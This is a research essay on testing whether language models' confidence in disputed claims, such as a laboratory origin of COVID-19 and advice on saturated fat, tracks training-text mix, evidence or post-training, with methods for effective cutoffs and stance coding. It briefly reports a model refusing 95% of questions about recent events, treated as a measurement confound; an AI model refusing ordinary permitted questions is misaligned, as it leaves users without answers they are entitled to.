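The CIA's change is a good example of a text-led change. Klepper (2025) reported in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* that the agency had no new intelligence. The review had begun under the Biden administration, and the CIA's new director released it two days after taking office. The Daily Mail wrote in its headline that the virus "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory, omitting the CIA's low confidence and its view that a natural origin remained plausible. A model trained on many such headlines could learn a much stronger claim than the CIA made.

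In April 2025 the Trump administration went further and published the White House page *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". The page replaced some government websites about COVID-19, so it also removed older official text from the web. In 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which treats a laboratory origin as established. Yet in the January 2025 memo, which the same office released, four agencies and the Council favor an animal source. A model that gives extra weight to official sources would therefore give extra weight to both sides.

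### A timeline in two columns

Placing the main events side by side shows how seldom the evidence and the public text changed together.

| Date | Published evidence | Public text and official positions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Genome analysis favors a natural origin | Most discussion dismisses a laboratory origin |
| February 2021 | | Facebook starts removing claims that the virus is man-made |
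| May 2021 | | Facebook drops the rule |
| August 2021 | | US agencies publish a split assessment |
| 2022 | Case map and early genomes point to the market | |
| February to June 2023 | | Energy Department joins the FBI; ODNI reports all agencies' positions |
| 2024 | Study finds the virus and susceptible animals in one part of the market | |
| January 2025 | | CIA shifts toward a research incident |
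| April 2025 | | White House presents a laboratory origin as fact |
| June 2025 | WHO advisory group calls animal spillover best supported | WHO's director-general keeps all hypotheses open |
| 2026 | Weissman calculates odds favoring research | ODNI page treats a laboratory origin as established |

Exact dates matter when a model's cutoff falls close to an event. ODNI (2021) released the key findings of its first assessment on August 27 and the full declassified text on October 29. A model with a September 2021 cutoff could have been trained on the agencies' conclusions but not on most of their reasoning.

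### Predictions for models with different cutoffs

A timeline of events doesn't show the proportion of supporting to opposing documents, so a tester would have to count them. If the supporting share rose as the events suggest, the three explanations make different predictions about a model's confidence that the virus came from a research accident.

| Data cutoff | Follows the text mix | Follows the published evidence | Held in place by post-training |
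|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Low | Below 50%, since the evidence is thin but leans natural | Set by the developer |
| End of 2021 | Higher | About the same | No change |
| End of 2023 | Higher again | Lower, after the market studies | No change |
| End of 2025 | Higher again | About the same or slightly lower | No change |

The most useful comparison is between the ends of 2021 and 2023, because text and evidence should move the model's confidence in opposite directions over that period. Between 2020 and 2021 the change was mainly in the text, so steady confidence over that period would fit both explanations other than text mix. The text-mix explanation predicts only modest rises throughout, since the dismissals of 2020 stay in later corpora.

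The evidence column assumes that most virologists have weighed the studies correctly. Someone who agreed with Weissman would fill it in differently, counting the DEFUSE proposal, which became public in September 2021, as strong new evidence for a research-related origin. Confidence should then rise under both of the first two explanations, so a fall between 2021 and 2023 would be more informative than a rise.

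Asking about all five propositions helps identify why a model's confidence changed. The agencies rejected the weapon claim in 2021 and again in 2023, while the volume of text linking the virus to a laboratory grew. If a model's confidence rose equally for an accident and a weapon, the cause would probably be that general association rather than anything specific about accidents. If the model learned what the market studies found, its confidence should also rise more for an origin at the market than for an origin in an animal elsewhere.

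### An old verdict preserved in a dataset

When researchers label claims as true or false, those labels can stay the same long after opinion changes. In *Drink Bleach or Do What Now?*, Dharawat, Lourentzou and colleagues (2020) introduced Covid-HeRA, a collection of 61,286 tweets sorted by how harmful their misinformation might be. They used an earlier dataset, CoAID, to identify which tweets were misinformation. Two ordinary social media users then judged whether each of those tweets could lead someone to harm their health, and flagged any that were rebuttals.

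"Lab-Made Coronavirus Triggers Debate" is one of the most common claims in the collection, with 152 tweets. Covid-HeRA files it under "Other", the category for misinformation unlikely to change anyone's health decisions. The claim is the headline of a 2015 article in *The Scientist* about an experiment in which researchers built a hybrid SARS-like virus. The headline was accurate, and the dispute was over what people who shared it in 2020 wanted readers to infer.

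In early 2023, Asher, Bohlman and Kleyensteuber questioned the label in *Not cool, calm or collected*, for which they had trained a misinformation detector on part of Covid-HeRA. They noted that the dataset treats support for a laboratory leak as misinformation and suggested that such labels might need correcting. But they overstated the evidence by writing that several US agencies had "concluded" that the virus most likely leaked. At the time, the FBI favored a leak with moderate confidence and the Energy Department with low confidence. The label also covers the claim that the virus was manufactured, which almost all the agencies still rejected that June. A single label can't record that the misinformation tag may be defensible for claims of engineering but wrong for claims of an accidental leak.

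In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, a study of YouTube search results, Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024) handled the same problem differently. They had a list of eight misinformation topics from professional fact-checkers, which included the "Lab Leak Theory". After consulting ODNI's 2023 report, they put videos that merely discussed the virus's origins in a separate category and kept the misinformation label for debunked claims, such as the claim that the virus was a bioweapon. Of the 3,075 videos they labeled to train their classifier, 228 went into the origins category. A video about a possible accident could therefore count as misinformation under one scheme and as neutral under the other.

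An old label could reach a language model in several ways. Dharawat and colleagues released only the tweets' identification numbers, so their files would not add the labeled tweets to a training corpus. The corpus could still contain their paper, which associates words such as "labmade" and "bioweapon" with conspiracy theories. A developer could also filter a corpus with a classifier trained on such labels, which would remove some of the text that supported the claim. That filter would have worked poorly here, because every neural classifier in the study misclassified the same 56 of 72 test tweets about an engineered virus.

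If a tester measures the text mix with ready-made labels and counts every tweet labeled as misinformation as false, the measurement will depend on judgments made in 2020. It is safer to record what each document claims and use the evidence ratings to judge whether the claim is true.

### Why single model answers prove little

Opper's six answers are among the few on this subject that include both the model names and the full reasoning, but they provide little evidence about training text. Opper gives no date for the session. Opper asked for a yes or no, so a model that was 55% sure would give the same answer as one that was 99% sure. The models come from six companies, and at least one, Sonar Pro, cited web sources, so its answer may reflect what it had just looked up.

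Grok 4.1 Fast described the FBI and the Energy Department as outliers with low confidence and left out the CIA, which had joined them in January 2025. That is roughly how things stood in 2023, as we would expect if most of the model's training text about the agencies predated the CIA's change. But the answer also listed the National Institutes of Health, a medical research agency, under US intelligence and understated the FBI's confidence, so the omission may simply be another error. Asking the same question many times would show whether the omission was consistent. Asking earlier and later Grok models the question, with web search turned off, would show whether the omission disappeared as the training text became more recent.

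## Example: official advice on dietary fat

For decades, US health officials advised people to eat less fat to protect their hearts. They later dropped their numerical limits on total fat and on cholesterol in food but kept the limit on saturated fat, which makes up much of the fat in butter, cheese and meat. The debate goes back to the 1960s, and most of it happened before anyone had trained a modern language model, so almost every available model learned from text that already included it. By contrast, a tester can look for models from most stages of the COVID-19 debate, which began in 2020.

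### Five claims about fat

"Fat is bad for the heart" combines at least five claims. Restated as facts about adults rather than as advice, they are:

- Eating less fat of every kind reduces heart disease.
- Eating less cholesterol reduces heart disease.
- Eating more saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol.
- Eating less saturated fat reduces heart disease.
- Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat reduces heart disease.

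LDL particles carry cholesterol through the blood and can deposit it in artery walls, so doctors treat a high LDL level as a warning sign. Polyunsaturated fat is the main kind in soybean, corn and sunflower oil. The claim about LDL is about a blood test result, while the others are about illness, so someone can accept that butter raises LDL and still doubt that giving it up prevents heart attacks.

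The last two claims differ because people who cut down on one food usually eat more of another. In *Meta-analyses of dietary exposures must consider energy adjustment*, Ortega, Tennant and colleagues (2025) checked 63 statistical models from 34 observational studies of saturated fat and cardiovascular disease (heart disease and stroke). In effect, 59 of the models compared saturated fat with whatever people ate in its place, though few of the researchers said so explicitly.

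The estimated effect of eating less saturated fat can change direction depending on what replaces it. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2009 analysis of 11 observational studies that estimated the effect of moving 5% of a person's calories out of saturated fat. Coronary disease was 13% less common if the calories went to polyunsaturated fat and 7% more common if they went to carbohydrate. The probability a model gives to "eating less saturated fat reduces heart disease" may therefore depend on whether it interprets the claim as replacing the fat with bread or with sunflower oil.

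### How the advice changed before 2026

The American Heart Association began recommending less saturated fat in 1961. A US Senate committee published national dietary goals in 1977, and the government issued its first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* in 1980. According to Undark (2026), the 1980 edition advised Americans to avoid too much saturated fat, and the 1990 edition set a limit of 10% of calories.

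The 2015–2020 edition (released in January 2016) dropped the earlier limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day. The advisory committee for that edition had also stopped recommending a cap on total fat. Neither change implied that the old advice was false, and the new edition still told people to eat as little cholesterol as possible. In 2020 a federal review, USDA's *What is the relationship between types of dietary fat consumed and risk*, found too little evidence to isolate the effect of cholesterol, partly because foods that contain it tend to contain saturated fat too. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) also no longer treats dietary cholesterol as a primary target for most people.

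The advice on saturated fat stayed much the same. The 2020–2025 edition kept the 10% limit for people aged two and older and recommended replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat, particularly polyunsaturated fat.

### What the January 2026 guidelines kept and changed

In January 2026 the US health and agriculture departments issued the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. They kept the limit on saturated fat, which "should not exceed 10% of total daily calories", but dropped the instruction to replace saturated fat with unsaturated fat. They now recommend full-fat dairy. For cooking, they put olive oil first, with butter and beef tallow as other options. They also call for more research on which fats best support long-term health.

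An independent advisory committee had proposed advice closer to the previous edition's. *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* lists which of the committee's proposals the departments accepted and rejected. They only partly accepted its proposal on the 10% limit and replacement. They rejected its advice to replace butter with vegetable oils and to choose low-fat or fat-free dairy from the age of two.

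Oddly, the departments kept the limit even though they argue in the same report that trials give no causal support for cutting saturated fat below 10% of calories. PBS reported that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the head of the Food and Drug Administration had signaled a bigger change than the final guidelines made. A law signed on January 14 then exempted milk fat from the limit in school meals, according to Astrup, Abodi and colleagues (2026), in *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease*.

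Heart organizations and nutritionists had mixed reactions to the guidelines. The American Heart Association's *New U.S. nutrition guidance emphasizes importance of healthier eating* welcomed them overall but continued to encourage low-fat dairy and warned that the advice on red meat could push some people over the limit for saturated fat. ConsultantLive reported that the American College of Cardiology praised the science-based recommendations. In Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, nutritionists at Stanford said they were relieved that the guidelines kept the limit but called the advice on saturated fat inconsistent.

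Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* illustrates the inconsistency with a calculation. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. The recommended three servings of dairy, taken as whole milk, full-fat Greek yogurt and cheddar, contain 17 grams. A tablespoon of butter adds 7, bringing the total to 24 before any meat. Astrup and colleagues also see a conflict between the limit and the advice on dairy, but would resolve it by abolishing the limit.

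These reactions make the stance of a document hard to code. Scientific American quoted a critic who called the guidelines "a sharp departure from long-standing advice", and a health department spokesman who said the guidelines were in line with the heart association's on the major issues. Each was right about part of the guidelines.

### What the trials found

The most cited summary of the trials is *Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It pooled 15 randomized trials lasting at least two years. People who cut saturated fat had 17% fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, but about the same number of deaths. 56 people without existing disease would have to cut down for about four years for one of them to avoid an event. An earlier version gave the reduction in events as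 21%, and *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* repeats that figure, so a model may have learned either number.

*Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria and kept only nine trials. *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) included 17 trials and separated people at low cardiovascular risk from those at high risk. In the table, a risk ratio of 0.83 means 17% fewer events. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, and if it includes 1, the result is also compatible with no effect.

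| Review | Trials (people) | Risk ratios | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 15 (56,675) | Cardiovascular events 0.83 (0.70–0.98); all deaths 0.96 (0.90–1.03) | Moderate for both |
| Yamada and colleagues | 9 (13,532) | Heart attacks 0.85 (0.71–1.02); all deaths 1.01 (0.89–1.14) | Some concerns about bias in seven trials, high risk in two |
| Steen and colleagues | 17 (66,337) | Non-fatal heart attacks 0.86 (0.70–1.06); all deaths 0.96 (0.88–1.06) | Low to moderate |

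The two reviews differ less in their estimates than in their conclusions. Yamada and colleagues conclude that cutting saturated fat cannot currently be recommended to prevent heart disease, yet their best estimate is 15% fewer heart attacks, with an interval that only just includes no effect. Their review had a quarter as many participants as Cochrane's, so it was less likely to detect a modest benefit.

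They left out the Women's Health Initiative, by far the largest trial in the other two reviews, because its researchers set out to reduce total fat. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake*, Nita Forouhi, a Cambridge epidemiologist, objects to including the trial for the same reason. The women in it also cut down on unsaturated fat and ate more carbohydrate, so it hardly tests the advice to switch from butter to vegetable oil.

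Cochrane's result also lost statistical significance when the reviewers omitted trials that changed other parts of the diet too. Astrup and colleagues point out that the risk ratio became 0.86, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.09, though the estimate itself barely changed.

Steen and colleagues found that cutting saturated fat had little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk. For those at high risk, they found low- to moderate-certainty evidence of important reductions in deaths and cardiovascular events. Forouhi thinks five years may be too short to see a difference in low-risk people. When polyunsaturated fat was the main replacement for saturated fat, the risk ratio for non-fatal heart attacks was 0.75 (0.58–0.99), a larger benefit than from cutting saturated fat in general.

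Many of these trials date from the 1960s and 1970s, and some of the most important "new" evidence is old data that researchers recovered. In the Sydney Diet Heart Study, men with heart disease replaced saturated fat with safflower oil, which is rich in polyunsaturated fat. The full results, published in 2013, showed more deaths among them than in the comparison group. *The Scientific Foundation* cites this trial and argues that earlier reviewers overstated the benefit of this substitution because unfavorable results had gone unpublished.

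They also reject a favorable trial from Oslo. The men on the experimental diet ate sardines in cod liver oil, which gave them about 40 times the average American intake of omega-3 fats, while the comparison group got a quarter of its calories from hydrogenated fats. These are good reasons not to credit vegetable oil with the whole benefit.

The official grades changed much more than the trials did. In 2020 the federal review gave a grade of "strong" to the evidence that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat reduces coronary events and cardiovascular deaths. In 2026 the departments reported moderate certainty that this replacement has no effect on deaths, and very low certainty about coronary events. The 2020 reviewers counted both observational studies and trials, while the 2026 report relies on trials and discounts some favorable ones. A tester who used official grades to measure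 the evidence would mistake this change in method for a change in findings.

Counting reviews would not solve the problem. Most of the 32 that Mansfeldt and colleagues examined showed no significant link between saturated fat and cardiovascular disease, but such reviews often reuse the same studies, and many don't account for what replaced the fat. J. Thomas Brenna of the University of Texas helped review evidence for the departments and also co-wrote both the Mansfeldt and the Astrup papers. He disclosed consulting work and a research grant from beef industry groups. The three documents count separately in the text mix, but a rater should not treat them as three independent assessments.

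### Where the evidence and the public argument moved

| Claim | Evidence | Official advice and public argument |
|---|---|---|
| Less total fat reduces heart disease | The largest low-fat trial showed no overall benefit | Federal limit gone since the 2015–2020 edition |
| Less dietary cholesterol reduces heart disease | Too little to isolate an effect | Federal limit gone since the 2015–2020 edition |
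| Saturated fat raises LDL | Strong, and stable | Little dispute about the effect; more about how much it matters |
| Less saturated fat reduces heart disease | Modest benefit, in dispute; weaker for low-risk people since 2025 | 10% limit since 1990; stronger official criticism in 2026 |
| Replacing it with polyunsaturated fat reduces heart disease | Some support from trials, in dispute | Federal advice until January 2026, then dropped |

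The claims about total fat and cholesterol are joint changes, because the case for each weakened before or around the time officials dropped the limit. The LDL claim is a possible control. In 2026 the departments accepted that replacing saturated fat lowers blood cholesterol and disputed only whether this prevents disease.

The replacement claim is the best candidate for a text-led change. Officials withdrew their support for it within weeks of a review that, if anything, supported it. Someone who thinks earlier reviewers gave too much weight to the Oslo trial could reply that officials were responding late to older evidence, but even then the advice changed years after the evidence did.

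### A slow change and a fast one

Models with 2023 and 2025 cutoffs have learned from nearly the same text about fat, because two years of new articles add little to what people had already written. The main trials and the 10% limit were also the same at both dates, so the two models' confidence should hardly differ, whether it follows the text or the evidence.

Stable answers would fit all three explanations, so a tester would learn very little from them. A large change would be more informative. If confidence in the replacement claim fell by 15 points between those two models, new text about fat would be an unlikely cause, and changed post-training or some general difference between the models would be more plausible. Dietary fat can therefore serve as a check on the COVID-19 comparison. If the same two models differ as much on fat as on the laboratory-origin claim, a tester should hesitate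 to attribute the COVID-19 result to newer text.

Because the dispute has lasted for decades, a recent corpus can contain the low-fat advice of the 1980s, later attacks on it and retrospective accounts of the whole dispute. People have written far more online since the 1990s than before, so the early advice is probably underrepresented relative to how long it lasted. A model might also merge the claims and treat the end of the cholesterol limit as a judgment on saturated fat. Asking the model about all five claims would help reveal this.

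### What the 2026 revision adds

The January 2026 guidelines turn part of this slow case into a fast one. The natural comparison is between a model with a training cutoff in late 2025 and one with a cutoff in late 2026 or later. Claude Fable 5's training data run to January 2026, so they could include only the first few weeks of reaction.

The claim that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat reduces heart disease best separates the explanations. If the guidelines produced enough text against vegetable oils, a model whose confidence depends on the mix of text should become less confident in this claim. A model whose confidence depends on the evidence should stay about as confident as before, or become slightly more so after the review by Steen and colleagues. The broader claim about eating less saturated fat is less useful because the review's finding on low-risk people and the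 new official criticism are both reasons to expect lower confidence.

The tester should also ask the model what limit the current guidelines set. If its answer is 10% but its confidence in the replacement claim has fallen, it may have learned the details of the revision. If its answer is that the government abolished the limit, it has probably learned the tone of the coverage instead. The question has to name the guidelines because other bodies set different limits. Mansfeldt and colleagues give 11% for the United Kingdom and 6% for the American Heart Association.

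As with the CDC's page, older text would dilute any effect. Suppose 30% of the documents written through 2025 about replacing saturated fat opposed it, and 60% of those written in 2026 did. To raise the overall share to 35%, there would have to be one new document for every five earlier ones, and one year of argument may not produce that many.

A strong test of the older changes requires training cutoffs that no current commercial model has. For cholesterol and total fat, one model's training text should end in 2014, before the advisory committee reported, and another's at the end of 2016 or later. For the recovered Sydney data, the cutoffs should be the end of 2012 and the end of 2013. To test the effect of the first federal guidelines, researchers would need one model trained only on text from 1976 or earlier and another whose training text continues into the early 1980s. They would have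 to train such models themselves on text from successive years, using scanned books, newspapers and journals instead of web pages for the 1970s.

### Tests of chatbots on nutrition

Chatbots have done badly on nutrition questions. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study in *BMJ Open* that tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five subjects, for a total of 250 answers. Two experts per subject rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The chatbots scored worst on nutrition and best on vaccines. They answered confidently with few caveats and refused only two questions, neither about nutrition.

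The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, so ordinary questions would probably have produced fewer bad answers. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, so a tester should use the same question form with every model.

The study can't show whether confidence changes as training text changes, because it tested each chatbot in a single month and had no earlier or later versions to compare. A confident tone also doesn't indicate a specific probability, since a chatbot could use the same firm wording for a claim it rated at 70% and one it rated at 95%. A poor score against scientific consensus does not show what caused the errors.

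The researchers nevertheless wrote of chatbots that "they do not reason or weigh evidence". Their results are compatible with that claim, but the experiment did not test it. Grading such answers would be harder now. In 2025 an expert could mark "replace butter with vegetable oil" as correct and cite the federal guidelines, but the current edition no longer contains that advice.

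## Working out what text each model learned from

The comparisons proposed for COVID-19 and dietary fat only work if the tester knows what text each model learned from. A developer usually publishes a single cutoff date, which at best marks the end of the corpus. The tester can't tell from that date how much text the corpus holds from each year, or how much of that text supports a given claim. The tester therefore has to estimate the model's effective cutoff on the subject and the mix of text up to that point.

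### Why the stated cutoff is not enough

A cutoff can mean different things. Anthropic, for example, gives separate dates for training data and reliable knowledge. Some developers publish no date. For their models, *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, lists the latest plausible date, inferred from the model's release and what the developer had disclosed about its predecessors.

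One corpus can also have several cutoffs. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on web pages up to December 2024, scientific preprints up to April 2023 and Wikipedia articles up to March 2023. The corpus's copy of the Wikipedia article on the origin of COVID-19 would therefore predate the US intelligence agencies' June 2023 report, although its web pages continue for 18 months after that report.

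### Finding the version a model predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

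Here *n* is the number of tokens in the passage and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens each time. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

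Models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile's makers had included three times. RedPajama's corpus had a copy from March 2023, but the model trained on it best predicted versions from mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's corpus, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023.

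A training corpus can contain much older text than its collection date suggests, for two reasons. First, most corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new crawl picks up a lot of old text. A 2023 crawl contained Wikipedia versions going back to 2016, because other websites had copied the articles and left them online. Second, the programs developers use to remove duplicates often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. In the RedPajama corpus, older versions of Wikipedia articles often survived in several copies, while the articles in the 2023 copy typically appeared once.

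The same thing probably happens to disputed claims. Articles from 2020 that dismissed a laboratory origin are still online, and a 2025 crawl could collect them again. A model trained on that crawl could then learn about the CIA's January 2025 assessment and still learn mostly from text written years earlier.

A tester could repeat the measurement with articles on vaccines or nutrition to get a model's effective cutoff for that subject. The results were stable with 100 articles but less so with 50. The method needs token probabilities, so it mostly works on open models.

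### Asking about dated events

Other methods need only a model's answers. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that people could not easily have predicted. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates after which the average score dropped.

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff, and when asked for its cutoff, the model output September 2021. A tester who relied on OpenAI's date would assume the model had learned from ten more months of text, though it shows little sign of having done so.

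Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop could mark the end of one stage of training, after which Anthropic added newer text more selectively. But scores for at least 13 of the models they tested, from nine companies, dropped in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. I think a shared cause is more likely, such as harder questions from that point on or a gap in web data that all nine companies used.

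Refusals also make it harder to tell what text a model learned from, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even if its corpus covered them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after December 2024. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the relevant text was in its training corpus. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in OLMo 2's open corpus. The 7-billion-parameter model missed about 30% of the questions based on web text, and the 32-billion-parameter model missed about 20%. Event questions therefore tend to understate what a corpus contained, especially for small models.

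*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent measurements. It contains 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and fits a line to each model's accuracy that starts flat, declines and then flattens out again. The table gives the first month of the lower flat part.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | First month at the lower level |
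|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Both OpenAI models had learned some facts from after their official cutoffs, possibly from newer text used in a later stage of training. A tester who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the "before" model for an event in April 2026 could therefore be comparing two models that both learned from text written after the event.

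Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite problem. Its training data run to July 2025, but its accuracy fell from 37% for facts from January 2025 to 27% for facts from February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The date of this drop is uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the estimate on random samples of the questions, the middle 90% of the estimated dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025.

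The date also depends on the subject. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its lower level in March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. A date estimated from financial knowledge may therefore be wrong for vaccines.

To check for changes in difficulty, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older models, which scored close to 25%. This check is weak because a model that is already guessing can't do much worse on harder questions. Testing whether a newer model stays accurate on questions from the months where an older one fails would help more.

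The tester should write questions about dated events in the dispute itself. For COVID-19, these could include which agency changed its position in January 2025 and what the WHO's advisory group concluded that June. The tester should avoid questions about whether the claim is true, because they would measure the same confidence that the test is meant to explain.

### The year implied by verb tense

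A model's use of verb tense also indicates which year it treats as current. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave base models the words "In [year] there" and examined their predictions for the next word. A model should favor "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" when the year is well beyond its training text. They defined the model's implied current year as the first year for which present and future forms were more probable than past ones.

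Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average. Estimates from the Wikipedia method were off by 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since Cheng and colleagues wanted to find which version of Wikipedia a model had mainly learned from, not when its corpus ended. For RedPajama, their estimate of mid-2019 described the Wikipedia text well, even though it was a poor guess at when the corpus ended. A tester who wants to know the text mix also needs to know which version of Wikipedia the model mainly learned from.

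Verb tense also shows why asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a post-trained version of OLMo 2 that it was a different year. The year the model stated changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. Shifting all the years in the post-training examples also shifted the stated year. A model's stated cutoff may therefore reflect its post-training examples.

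### Finding and dating the documents

A training cutoff only sets the latest date of the text a model could have learned from. To measure the mix of text about a claim, the tester has to find the documents that discuss it, remove duplicates and work out when each one was written.

Random sampling works for broad subjects. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled roughly 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each of several open corpora and found that about 5% leaned left or right. A single claim appears in far fewer documents, so the tester has to search for it. Ye and colleagues counted exact strings across the whole OLMo 2 corpus, which is precise but misses other wordings. The search terms should come from both sides of the dispute and from every period. A search for "lab leak" alone would miss articles about an "accidental release" from "the Wuhan institute".

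Removing duplicates lets the tester classify each text once, but the number of copies still matters because a model learns from each copy left in its corpus. Developers differ in how many they leave. For OLMo 3, removing exact copies cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The developers then kept only the most recently crawled document from each group of near-identical ones. A news agency story that 300 newspapers reprinted might appear once in that corpus and hundreds of times in a less thoroughly cleaned one.

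Each document needs two dates, the date it was crawled and the date it was written. The crawl date shows whether the document could have been in a model's corpus. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models trained on text filtered by crawl date to exclude anything collected after a given year. But *DHPLT* (2026) points out that the crawl date is only the latest date the document could have been written. The tester needs the date of writing to trace how opinion changed.

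Many pages carry a publication date. When the date is missing or unreliable, programs can estimate it from the page's vocabulary. *It's High Time* (2025) surveys the methods. Events in a dispute can also help date a page. For example, a page that mentions the CIA's January 2025 assessment can't have been written before then.

The mix of text in a corpus can change even when public opinion doesn't. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied three corpora built from Common Crawl. In 2017 the number of distinct web hosts doubled in one and tripled in the other two, as Common Crawl expanded its coverage. Later crawls also show growing signs of AI-written text. A model that follows the text mix would respond to such changes as it would to a shift in opinion, so the tester should measure the mix in the corpus instead of inferring it from polls or headlines.

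### Classifying stance

The next step is to label each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or taking no side. Having people label a sample first shows whether the categories are workable. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two people labeled 200 documents on eight policy issues. Their average agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it ranged from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on the environment. A classifier can hardly be more reliable than the labels it has to match. The study's classifier had an average precision of 77% (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 88% (the share of relevant documents it found).

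Smaller classifiers can also label a document's stance. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes one with 355 million parameters that, on topics left out of its training, scored 0.889 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall. The classifier does not label whether a document is correct.

Classification errors can hide part of a change. Suppose a classifier gives the opposite label to 10% of the supporting documents and 10% of the opposing ones. If the true supporting share is 10%, the classifier will report 18%, because it mislabels so many of the opposing documents. If the true share is 55%, it will report 54%. A real rise of 45 points then looks like a rise of 36. If *m* is the measured share, the tester can recover the true one:

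$$\text{true share} = \frac{m - 0.10}{0.80}$$

This requires a good estimate of the error rate, which may change as the vocabulary of the dispute changes. The hand-labeled sample should therefore include documents from every period.

### Kinds of text about a dispute

Stance alone doesn't fully describe a document. Text about a disputed claim comes in at least four kinds, shown here with invented sentences.

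| Kind of text | Example | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assertion | "The virus escaped from a laboratory." | Supports |
| Report of what others believe | "The FBI thinks a laboratory accident is most likely." | No side, unless the writer agrees or disagrees |
| Fact-check | "Did the virus escape from a laboratory? There is no evidence that it did." | Depends on the verdict; here, opposes |
| Account of how opinion changed | "Experts dismissed the idea in 2020, but many now take it seriously." | Often no side |

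A fact-check usually repeats the claim before rejecting it, so even a document that argues against a laboratory origin can strengthen a model's association between "virus" and "laboratory". A model trained on reports of the FBI's view could learn only what the FBI thinks, or it could become more confident in the claim itself.

Accounts of how opinion changed may matter most for this test. They appear only after the change, so a model trained before then can't have learned from them. A few hundred of them would barely alter the shares of supporting and opposing documents, but they say that the old view has lost support. A model that learned from them could become more confident in the new view well before those shares shifted. A tester who counted only supporting and opposing documents might then conclude that the model was following the evidence.

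The tester should therefore record the kind of text separately from its stance, then calculate the mix with and without each kind. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) includes instructions for a model to sort sentences by whether they express the writer's own view. The tester would need to adapt these instructions because they group statements of fact with reports of other people's opinions, so "The virus escaped from a laboratory" could end up in the same category as "The FBI thinks it did".

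### Stance balance and accumulated text

Stance balance summarizes the labels in one number. If *s* documents support a claim and *o* oppose it, then:

$$\text{stance balance} = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

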